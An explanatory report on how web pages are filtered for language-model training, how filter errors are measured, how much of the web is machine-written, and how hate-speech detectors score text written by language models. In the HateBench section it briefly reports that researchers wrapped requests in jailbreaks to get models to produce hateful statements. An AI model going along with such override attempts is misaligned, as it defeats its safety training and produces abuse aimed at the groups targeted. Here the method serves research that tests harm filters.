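# Harm and Quality Filters on a Web Increasingly Written by Language Models

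## How web pages are filtered for training, and how a filter's errors are measured

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of text, its training corpus, most of which comes from the web. Before training, developers run programs on the crawled pages to remove spam, duplicates and pages in the wrong language. Many also run trained models, called classifiers, on the pages that remain. A harm classifier scores text for hate, abuse, dangerous instructions or similar harms, so that developers can remove or review high-scoring pages. A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles text that developers have picked as good training material, so that they can drop low-scoring pages.

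When developers first built these filters, people had written nearly all of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. Machine-written text here means text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote, which is called "AI-generated text" in most of the research.

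A harm classifier might miss hateful or dangerous text when the prose is fluent and polite. It might also remove harmless pages because they contain wording common in language models' output. A quality classifier might score machine-written pages higher than human-written ones. Models trained on the filtered text then write more of the web, so any such bias could grow. Checking for these problems requires knowing what filters do to a page and how researchers count a filter's mistakes.

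### From crawl to corpus

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pipeline for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few with a published count for each step. It began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Suppose one of these documents was a 900-word English article about fasting from a small wellness site, with a menu at the top and a "read more" link at the bottom.

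First, a text extraction program strips out the page's code and keeps the readable text. Next, developers check the page's address. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses contained banned words, mainly to remove spam and adult sites. Other developers use ready-made lists of sites. The list used in *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German-language model, covers adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Checking an address against a list ignores the page's text, so the fasting article passes unless its site is on the list.

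Some pipelines also match keywords in the text itself. This takes little compute but is imprecise. A page on suicide prevention and a page that encourages suicide share much of their vocabulary, so a keyword list treats them alike.

The heavy cutting happens in the heuristic rules, which are simple tests of length, symbols and repetition that involve no judgement about meaning. In Olmo 3 the early steps removed these shares of the starting pool:

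| Step | Pages it removes | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Address lists | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short or very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | Pages that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with almost nothing left once menu text and stray numbers go | 2.8% |
| Language identification | Pages not in English | 2.4% |
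| Sentence rules | Pages with fewer than five sentences, or many suspect ones | 3.7% |

About 15% of the documents survived, or 38.7 billion. The fasting article loses its "read more" line and otherwise gets through.

The figure for language in the table is small, probably because the earlier rules in Olmo 3 had already removed most foreign-language pages. Ettinger and colleagues kept pages that the language identifier scored at least 0.65 for being English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of Common Crawl documents count as English at the same cut-off. The shares in the table therefore depend on the order of the steps.

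Deduplication then shrank the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages from inside the remaining pages, which removed 14% of all text by size. Ettinger and colleagues kept the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. As a result, when a site republishes an old article with light edits, by hand or by machine, the edited version stays, a side effect they do not discuss.

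A harm classifier would typically run somewhere around this point, but the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web text do not include one for hate or abuse. Besides the address list, they have a topic classifier with "Adult Content" among its 24 labels. Several other open corpora do use harm classifiers:

- Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, ran two small toxicity classifiers over a corpus of openly licensed text. Both had learned from the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels.
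- *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a classifier called Celadon, which scores text for violence and for four kinds of bias. It learned from 600,000 samples of public-domain text out of libraries and other heritage collections.
- *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss open model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. They learned mostly from the same heritage collection as Celadon, though their job was to filter modern web pages.

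The classifiers were trained on comments or on old books and newspapers, but the web pages to be filtered were neither. Machine-written pages differ even more from these training examples. That difference alone does not prove that the classifiers fail on machine-written pages, but it is a reason not to assume that their published accuracy applies to them.

*Apertus* also reports that its developers did not run the toxicity filter on two large English corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu. The developers considered these corpora sufficiently filtered because a classifier for educational value had already selected their pages.

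The quality score comes last, and in Olmo 3 it determined both which pages were kept and how often each was repeated. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages in each topic into 20 quality tiers and sampled more heavily from the higher ones. In their published example curve, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times each. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one for every 80 in the original crawl. If the fasting article reached the top tier, the model may have trained on it several times.

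Commercial developers publish much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl text among the training data and mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. For illegal content, it names keyword rules, matching against the digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers as possible measures. According to the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content. Neither description gives a threshold or an error rate, so nearly all measurements of such filters come from open projects.

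### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier's output for a page is a score, often between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes every page that scores above it. Given a set of pages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, each page then falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a harmful page that the filter removes, and a false negative is a harmful page that it lets through. A false positive is a harmless page that it removes, and a true negative is a harmless page that it keeps. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

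- **Recall** is the share of harmful pages that the filter removes: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- **The false negative rate**, or miss rate, is the share of harmful pages that it lets through: 1 − recall.
- **Precision** is the share of removed pages that really were harmful: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless pages that it removes: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).
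- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Raising a filter's threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. *DETER* (2026) gives an example with a classifier for medical text, which stands in for knowledge that a developer might want to keep out of a model. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, F1 was 0.78. The experiment needed a set with very few non-medical pages, so the researchers used a stricter threshold, at which precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.51. Almost everything they selected was medical, but they missed about half of the medical pages. That precision and recall give an F1 of 0.66. An error rate means little without its threshold, because the same classifier produced both results.

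By contrast, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, accepted the loss of harmless pages in order to miss few dangerous ones. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their simplest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a keyword list, which cut 9.36% of documents in the last stage of training. When they had a trained classifier recheck those documents, it cleared nearly half of them, reducing the cut to 4.96%.

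Some developers set the threshold by rank instead of by score. In *Apertus*, they removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, describes a fixed limit instead. Documents with a toxicity score above 3 went into a separate set of 2.9 million, or 0.8%, while 372 million were kept. Portuguese is also one of the nine languages in *Apertus*. The two classifiers and corpora differ, so this comparison doesn't test either, but it shows that "we filtered for toxicity" can refer to very different shares of documents.

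A cut by rank also removes the same share of pages however much harm there is. Suppose that the filter removes the top 5% of pages by score, that 24% of pages are machine-written, and that none of those score in the top 5%. Every removed page is then human-written, and the filter removes 6.6% of human-written pages instead of 5%, even though the classifier has made no new scoring errors.

### HarmFormer, a harm filter for whole web pages

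Most harm classifiers were developed on sentences and comments. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) introduced HarmFormer, a harm classifier for whole web pages, and reported its errors in unusual detail.

The scheme sorts pages into three classes. A safe page is unrelated to any of the listed harms. A topical page, such as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders, discusses a harm without promoting it. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps people carry it out. The scheme applies separately to five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. The fasting article would be topical if it explained the dangers of a ten-day fast, and toxic if it urged readers with an eating disorder to try one. The topical class is meant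 to let a developer drop toxic pages and keep topical ones.

Two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand, with fairly high agreement (0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mendu and colleagues used these pages to test a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They then had GPT-4o label 3 million pages with that prompt, and trained HarmFormer on a balanced selection of about 250,000 of them. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than GPT-4o, and it needs little enough computing power to run over a large crawl.

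The results for the toxic class need two pairs of columns because GPT-4o is scored against the experts' labels and HarmFormer against GPT-4o's labels.

| Category | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
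| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All toxic pages | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer's overall recall is 0.81, but its recall varies widely by category. It finds 88% of toxic sexual pages, 57% of toxic pages with ideological harm, and only 44% of those in the hate and violence category. Pornography has a distinctive vocabulary, while recognizing hate and disinformation depends more on understanding what a writer is claiming and why. The classifier often confuses pages that report hateful statements with pages that make them.

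HarmFormer's figures also reflect GPT-4o's mistakes, because they measure agreement with GPT-4o. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic. If both recall rates held on the same pages, both models would flag about 64% of the pages that the experts called toxic (0.79 × 0.81), and only 27% for hate and violence. HarmFormer would also catch some pages that GPT-4o missed, so its true recall is probably higher. On a separate OpenAI set of short, human-labelled texts, it found 84% of the toxic ones, with a precision of 0.64. Some of the per-category figures are also unreliable because the hand-labelled set has only 43 toxic pages for hate and violence and 12 for self-inflicted harm.

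For comparison, Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google, on the 491 hand-labelled pages. They split each page into 500-character pieces and gave the page the highest score among them. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.51, so about half of the toxic pages got through. Part of the reason is that Perspective mostly targets hateful, sexual and biased language, while the test also covers drug markets and health disinformation. These results can't be fairly compared with HarmFormer's 0.81, which was measured on different pages labelled by GPT-4o.

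Older filters, which use rules and keyword lists, leave some harmful text in. GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of sampled Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two corpora that developers had made from Common Crawl with such filters. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had a language model label 328,472 individual lines from FineWeb, and it labelled 0.74% as offensive or inappropriate. They then trained a small classifier on those labels, and it was worse at separating this class from the rest than any other class.

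Mendu and colleagues do not report separate figures for human-written and machine-written pages. HarmFormer misses 56% of toxic pages about hate and violence, but their figures do not show whether it misses a larger share of those written by language models.

### Under-flagging and over-flagging

To ask that question precisely, fix one classifier and one threshold, and compute each error rate twice, once for human text and once for machine-written text. Under-flagging means that the filter misses a larger share of harmful machine-written text than of equally harmful human text:

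miss rate (machine) − miss rate (human) > 0

Over-flagging means that the filter removes a larger share of harmless machine-written text than of comparable harmless human text:

false positive rate (machine) − false positive rate (human) > 0

A classifier could make both kinds of error at once, letting through polite machine-written propaganda while removing harmless machine-written pages about religion or migration. The retention rate is the share of a given kind of page that a filter keeps. For harmless pages, it equals 1 minus the false positive rate.

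Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "equally harmful" and "comparable". Human-written and machine-written pages on the web differ in many ways besides authorship, and any of these differences can produce a gap by itself.

A filter can miss a larger share of harmful pages among machine-written text than among human text simply because the two cover different topics. HarmFormer's recall is 0.88 for sexual content and 0.57 for ideological harm. Suppose authorship has no effect on these rates, 80% of harmful human pages are sexual and 20% ideological, and harmful machine-written pages have the opposite mix. The filter would then miss 18% of the harmful human pages and 37% of the harmful machine-written ones.

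Page length affects a classifier's errors differently depending on how the classifier handles long pages. HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 750 English words, so it would not process a dangerous tip in the last paragraph of the 900-word fasting article. Taking the highest score among many pieces, as Mendu and colleagues did with Perspective, makes false alarms more likely on long pages. If each harmless piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a page of 10 pieces would have a 10% chance and a page of 40 pieces a 33% chance. *DETER* describes a third method, which averages the pieces into one representation, so a single bad paragraph has less weight in a long document.

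Like page length, the share of a page that unwanted content takes up can affect how a page-level filter treats it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured this share for medical text. A page-level classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many documents that were mostly about something else also contained a small medical portion. If machine-written pages tend to spread harmful content more thinly than human-written pages do, or to concentrate it more, a page-level filter will treat the two differently for that reason.

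Human and machine-written texts can also be matched on explicitness, meaning how openly they state their harm. A filter catches a page full of slurs more easily than one that makes the same case by insinuation, so if language models use fewer slurs, it will miss more of what they write. One could fairly object that matching on explicitness would erase the effect developers should worry about, but both comparisons are useful. The unmatched gap measures the harm that reaches the corpus, while the matched gap shows whether machine authorship matters once two texts say the same thing equally openly. The matched gap therefore helps a developer decide whether to retrain the classifier on machine-written examples or simply on subtler ones.

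A filter's test scores may not carry over to real web pages if the test documents differ from those pages. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, an AI developer, tried six ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled pages, so they had a language model write both the harmful and the harmless test documents. The best method, a large model with written instructions, reached an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. This ranking did not hold on the real training corpus. Filtering with the small model alone reduced what the trained language model knew about such weapons, but adding the large model as a second check raised that knowledge slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pages differed too much from the synthetic test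 documents. The test documents were answers to exam-style questions, so they differed from real pages in format and topic as well as authorship, and the result does not measure under-flagging. It does suggest caution about applying error rates from machine-written test sets to crawled pages. The same caution applies to using error rates from human-written test sets for machine-written pages.

An example, in which every number except the 24% share of machine-written pages is illustrative, shows why a filter's overall error rate is not enough. Of 1,000,000 pages, 24% are machine-written and the rest are human-written, and 3% of each group is harmful. The filter misses 20% of the harmful human-written pages and 40% of the equally harmful machine-written ones.

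| | Human-written | Machine-written | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 760,000 | 240,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful pages | 22,800 | 7,200 | 30,000 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% | 24.8% |
| Harmful pages let through | 4,560 | 2,880 | 7,440 |

The overall miss rate in the last column is 24.8%, not far from the 20% that a test on human text would have predicted. That column alone doesn't show that machine-written pages make up 24% of the crawl but 39% of the harm that gets through. If their share of the crawl rose to half and nothing else changed, the overall miss rate would reach 30%.

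False positives can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the filter removes 1% of harmless human pages and 4% of harmless machine-written ones. The overall false positive rate is then just 1.7%, but because harmless pages far outnumber harmful ones, the filter removes 16,684 harmless pages along with the 22,560 harmful pages it catches. Its precision is therefore only 57%.

Finding such gaps in a real crawl is laborious. A random sample of 1,000 pages from this example would contain about 30 harmful pages, seven of them machine-written, which is far too few to tell a 20% miss rate from a 40% one. Collecting 100 harmful machine-written pages by random sampling would require labelling nearly 14,000 pages for both harm and authorship.

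## How much of the web is machine-written

The 24% in these examples comes from Visokay and colleagues. Other estimates from 2026 range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers count different things. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of machine writing on 10% of English pages. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) that half of new articles are machine-written. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted whole websites and classified 21% as mostly machine-written. All four studies sampled from Common Crawl.

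| Study | What it counts | Among which pages or sites | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages that a model wrote or edited | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages that one detector flags | English pages | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages that one detector flags | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% (July 2026) |
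| Graphite | Articles that are mostly machine-written | New English articles of at least 100 words | 49.9% (early 2026) |
| He and Govindan | Sites whose prose is mostly machine-written | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | 20.9% (January to July 2026) |

### Old pages and new articles

The estimated share of machine-written pages depends most on the age of the pages. A crawl mixes new pages with many that people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages published after that date, the share rose from 10% to 35%, which matches what Dolezal and colleagues found for new pages in the Internet Archive. But keeping only dated pages also changes the kind of page in the sample because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset.

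Graphite's sample is even narrower. Its 55,400 pages all had a publication date and code that marks a page as an article. Three commercial detectors scored each page, and Graphite averaged the results. Each detector flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed fewer than 2% of test articles that Graphite generated with recent models. The test articles were unedited, so the miss rate may be higher for drafts that a person has edited. Error rates below 2% can't explain the gap between 35% and 50%. The choice of articles probably explains it, since companies publish machine-written articles to attract search traffic, and the code that marks them as articles helps search engines recognise them.

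Even 50% is far below some earlier forecasts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report's prediction that 90% of online content would be machine-made by 2026.

Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of the whole crawl has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year over that time, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. Both trends can be right, because the share of new articles only approached 50% towards the end of the earlier period, so pages added since then have been more heavily machine-written. If the share among all new pages also stays near half, growth in the total share should slow as it gets closer to half.

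### How Visokay and colleagues reached 24%

Visokay and colleagues used 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. In each snapshot they ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how well linked those are, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They took every domain in the top tier, because it has only about 900, and sampled domains from the other five. They then drew random pages from each domain. They kept pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which ruled out 42% of all captured pages. This left 5.1 million pages.

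They then ran two AI-text detectors, models that estimate whether text is machine-written. Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples of human, edited and machine-written text, scored every page. Binoculars scored only pages with some English. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

Visokay and colleagues then corrected for the detectors' errors. To measure false positives, they used crawls from before 2022, when very little of the web was machine-written, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from those years and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

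Some of those early flags might have been correct, so the researchers ran Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The false positives also clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

Machine-written pages that a detector misses are harder to measure because the crawl has no pages labelled as machine-written. Visokay and colleagues used benchmark collections instead. Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine-written English text in one, but only 36% of the machine-written non-English text in another.

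With both error rates, one can work back from the share of pages flagged to the share that is machine-written:

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the true machine-written share, s is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose that Open Pangram flags 30% of a group of pages and catches 72% of machine-written ones. If the pages are only in English, with a false positive rate of 4.5%, about 38% are machine-written. If they are bilingual, with a false positive rate of 28.5%, about 3% are.

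Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that applies this logic separately to each combination of language, page length, link tier and domain type, and combines the evidence from both detectors. They then weighted each combination by its number of pages in the crawl, because they had deliberately oversampled the top link tier. Their estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

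The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. A rise in flags after 2022 could come from more machine-written text or from more false positives, and the crawl alone can't distinguish the two. The published model lets the error rates change once, after the early crawls. Reasonable variations on it gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false positive rate drift continuously. That model fitted the data about equally well and gave estimates from 9% to 22%.

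The second detector, Binoculars, does little to settle this, because in the latest crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Newer language models may be part of the reason. He and Govindan built their site classifier on Binoculars. The classifier recognised the sites they had made with the website builder Wix in 2025, but in September 2026 it missed all 67 they made with Wix's new version. They therefore treat their own 20.9% estimate as a lower bound. The 24% estimate relies mostly on Open Pangram, so it would be too low if that detector also misses more text from newer models than the benchmarks suggest.

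### Why Pew's figure is lower

The gap between 24% and Pew's 10% is larger than it looks because Pew counted only English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Both teams used Open Pangram, but on different text. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length, so pages with almost no prose stay in the total and lower the percentage. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if the main text weren't extracted first. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which is below the range.

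Pew Research Center's stricter cut-off might account for the rest. Pew chose one that brought Open Pangram's results close to those of a commercial Pangram model. At that cut-off, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A detector that wrongly flags fewer pages usually misses more machine-written ones, and Pew did not correct for misses. If its cut-off missed 28% of machine-written pages, as Open Pangram did on one of Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks, then 10% flagged would mean that about 13% were machine-written.

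The figure from Visokay and colleagues is more useful than Pew's for questions about filtering, because filters drop most pages with almost no text anyway. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly a quarter."

### Where the machine-written pages are

Both studies find far more machine-written text on commercial domains than on those of universities and governments.

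| Domain type | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .net | 20.4% | not reported |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Language and page length explain only part of the difference between domain types. After Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of languages, page lengths and link tiers, the gap between .com and .gov shrank from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

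The share is also higher on sites that get fewer links. It is 11.6% in the top tier, which includes Wix, Harvard and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the lowest. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since 2021. They consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The small wellness site with the fasting article would probably be there too. Raw counts would have understated the gap between tiers, because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of early English pages in the top tier and only 2.7% in the lowest.

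Much machine-written text seems to be published for money. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a paid service, on 80% of mostly machine-written sites and 60% of other sites. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belong to plumbers, clinics and similar local businesses, while some exist mainly for advertising. The largest group sharing an advertising account consisted of 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs. Personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-written.

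A site's age is a poor guide to who writes it now. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 68% already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some use abandoned domain names that have new owners. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later hosted advice on injuries. A list of site addresses based on each site's past would miss such changes.

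### Small sites already lose many pages to filters

Machine-written text is most common on small commercial sites, and filters already remove many human-written pages from such sites. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to identify its subject and its owner's occupation. Nearly all of these pages date from before ChatGPT's release or soon after. One set of heuristic rules, first used for the 2021 model Gopher, removed 40% of pages in a group of online shops and 19% in a group of legal sites. It also removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Pages from the heavily filtered groups often listed products or relied on pictures.

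Quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that harm filters have the side effect of making groups vulnerable to discrimination even rarer in training data.

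Lucy and colleagues grouped sites by subject and occupation, while Visokay and colleagues grouped them by links, so the exact overlap is unknown. It is probably large enough that crude remedies would remove many human-written pages. Even in the lowest link tier, 72.5% of pages are human-written. A developer who dropped that tier to avoid machine-written text would lose about 2.6 human-written pages for each machine-written one, and the remaining pages would still include plenty of machine-written text.

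The overlap also makes it harder to test whether filters favour machine-written text. If machine-written pages are more likely to be on shop sites, a filter that removes many shop pages will seem to penalise machine-written text even if authorship has no effect on what it removes. A fair test therefore has to compare pages from the same kind of site.

### How much reaches training corpora, and how much is harmful

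The 24% describes one recent crawl, and a training corpus can have a very different share of machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of the web was close to zero before 2022 and only about 11% in January 2025. Olmo 3's data pool, whose crawls end in 2024, must therefore have had far less than 24%. A developer who used only recent crawls would start with a much higher share than Olmo 3's.

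Some routine filtering steps would raise the machine-written share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with at least 300 words are machine-written, compared with about 15% of those under 150 words. Keeping only the longer pages would raise the share from 24% to 30%, before any quality classifier was applied. Keeping only English pages would also raise it. The length estimate assumes that detectors catch short and long machine-written pages equally well, so the real difference could be smaller.

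He and Govindan offer some direct evidence that machine-written pages survive rule-based filters. Before classifying any site, they applied the quality rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, which reject pages with heavy repetition or too few ordinary words. About 85% of the pages that reached this step passed, and every site they classified as mostly machine-written had at least 15 pages that passed. They did not measure separate pass rates for human-written and machine-written pages or test a trained quality classifier.

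Even less is known about harm, because none of the four studies scored pages for it. If machine-written pages were toxic at the 4.1% rate that Mendu and colleagues found in their Common Crawl sample, toxic machine-written pages would make up about 1% of the August 2026 crawl. The real rate could be much lower, because many of these pages advertise plumbers and clinics. The kind of harm may differ too. Explicit pornography, which HarmFormer mostly catches, made up 78% of the toxic content in that sample. If harmful machine-written pages more often contain false health advice or political disinformation, HarmFormer would miss more of them.

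## Hate-speech detectors tested on machine-written text

To test whether a harm classifier treats machine-written text differently, researchers need texts with known authors and human labels for harm. Crawled pages have neither, so some researchers prompt language models to write hateful and harmless statements, then run existing detectors on them. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *HATEBENCH* with six language models and eight detectors.

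The results are relevant to training filters because developers have used one of the eight detectors, Google's Perspective, on training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 29 papers that used it this way. However, hate speech is only one of the harms that a training filter might target.

### What HateBench measured

Shen and colleagues gave each model six short requests about each of 34 identity groups, such as Buddhists, refugees or people with impaired hearing. Three requests asked for something toxic, harmful or negative about the group. The other three asked for something good, something positive, or just something. The researchers sent each request three times unaltered and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training. This produced 11,016 responses in total.

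Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. Two read each one, and the third settled disagreements. They used the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers language that attacks or demeans people because of who they are. Swearing alone did not count. After setting aside 3,178 refusals, they had 7,838 texts, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless. About 91% of the hateful ones came from jailbroken requests. The labellers agreed well overall (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha), but less well (0.61) on texts from OPT, an older open model from Meta.

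F1 in HateBench is the average of two scores, one for finding the hateful texts and one for finding the harmless ones. The last column below is calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of texts of each kind.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.808 | 8% |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.896 | 19% |
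| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.845 | 19% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.821 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 22% |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.895 | 31% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.858 | 28% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.814 | 30% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 29% |

Seven of the eight detectors have higher recall than precision, and they wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless texts than the share of hateful texts they miss. Perspective, for example, misses 13% of the hateful texts and flags 22% of the harmless ones. The exception is TweetHate, an open model trained on 13 collections of tweets, which misses 19% of the hateful texts and flags 8% of the harmless ones.

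So on these texts, false alarms are the more common problem. Whether that amounts to over-flagging depends on the rate for comparable human text.

### Why F1 falls on GPT-4's texts

The detectors' scores vary a lot depending on which model wrote the text. The table gives F1 for the two commercial detectors and for TweetHate.

| Written by | Hateful texts | Harmless texts | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
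|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 422 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 726 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 440 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 820 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 966 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| OPT | 310 | 823 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| People (online comments) | – | – | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.742 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models because their performance fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Perspective, however, caught more of GPT-4's hateful texts, about 98% compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues don't report recall for each model, but one can work it out from F1 and the counts in the table. Perspective did worse on harmless texts, where its accuracy fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4, which means that it wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's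 harmless texts.

A small part of the drop in Perspective's F1 score is due to GPT-4 writing far fewer hateful texts than GPT-3.5. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates on GPT-4's mix of hateful and non-hateful texts, its F1 would have been about 0.84. False alarms account for the rest of the drop to 0.621.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4's texts were harder to read and less predictable than GPT-3.5's, and they contained more profanity. Among the harmless texts, 53% of GPT-4's had profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One of GPT-4's texts praised women for their multitasking, with several swear words for emphasis, and Moderation flagged it as hate.

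Profanity could explain nearly all of Perspective's false alarms. Suppose that it flags a share *a* of harmless texts with profanity and a share *b* of those without, whichever model wrote them. Then:

GPT-3.5: 0.17*a* + 0.83*b* = 0.185

GPT-4: 0.53*a* + 0.47*b* = 0.537

The solution is *a* ≈ 1.00 and *b* ≈ 0.02, which means Perspective would flag nearly every harmless text that contains profanity and very few of the others. This doesn't prove the explanation, because two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution, but the values could easily have fallen outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

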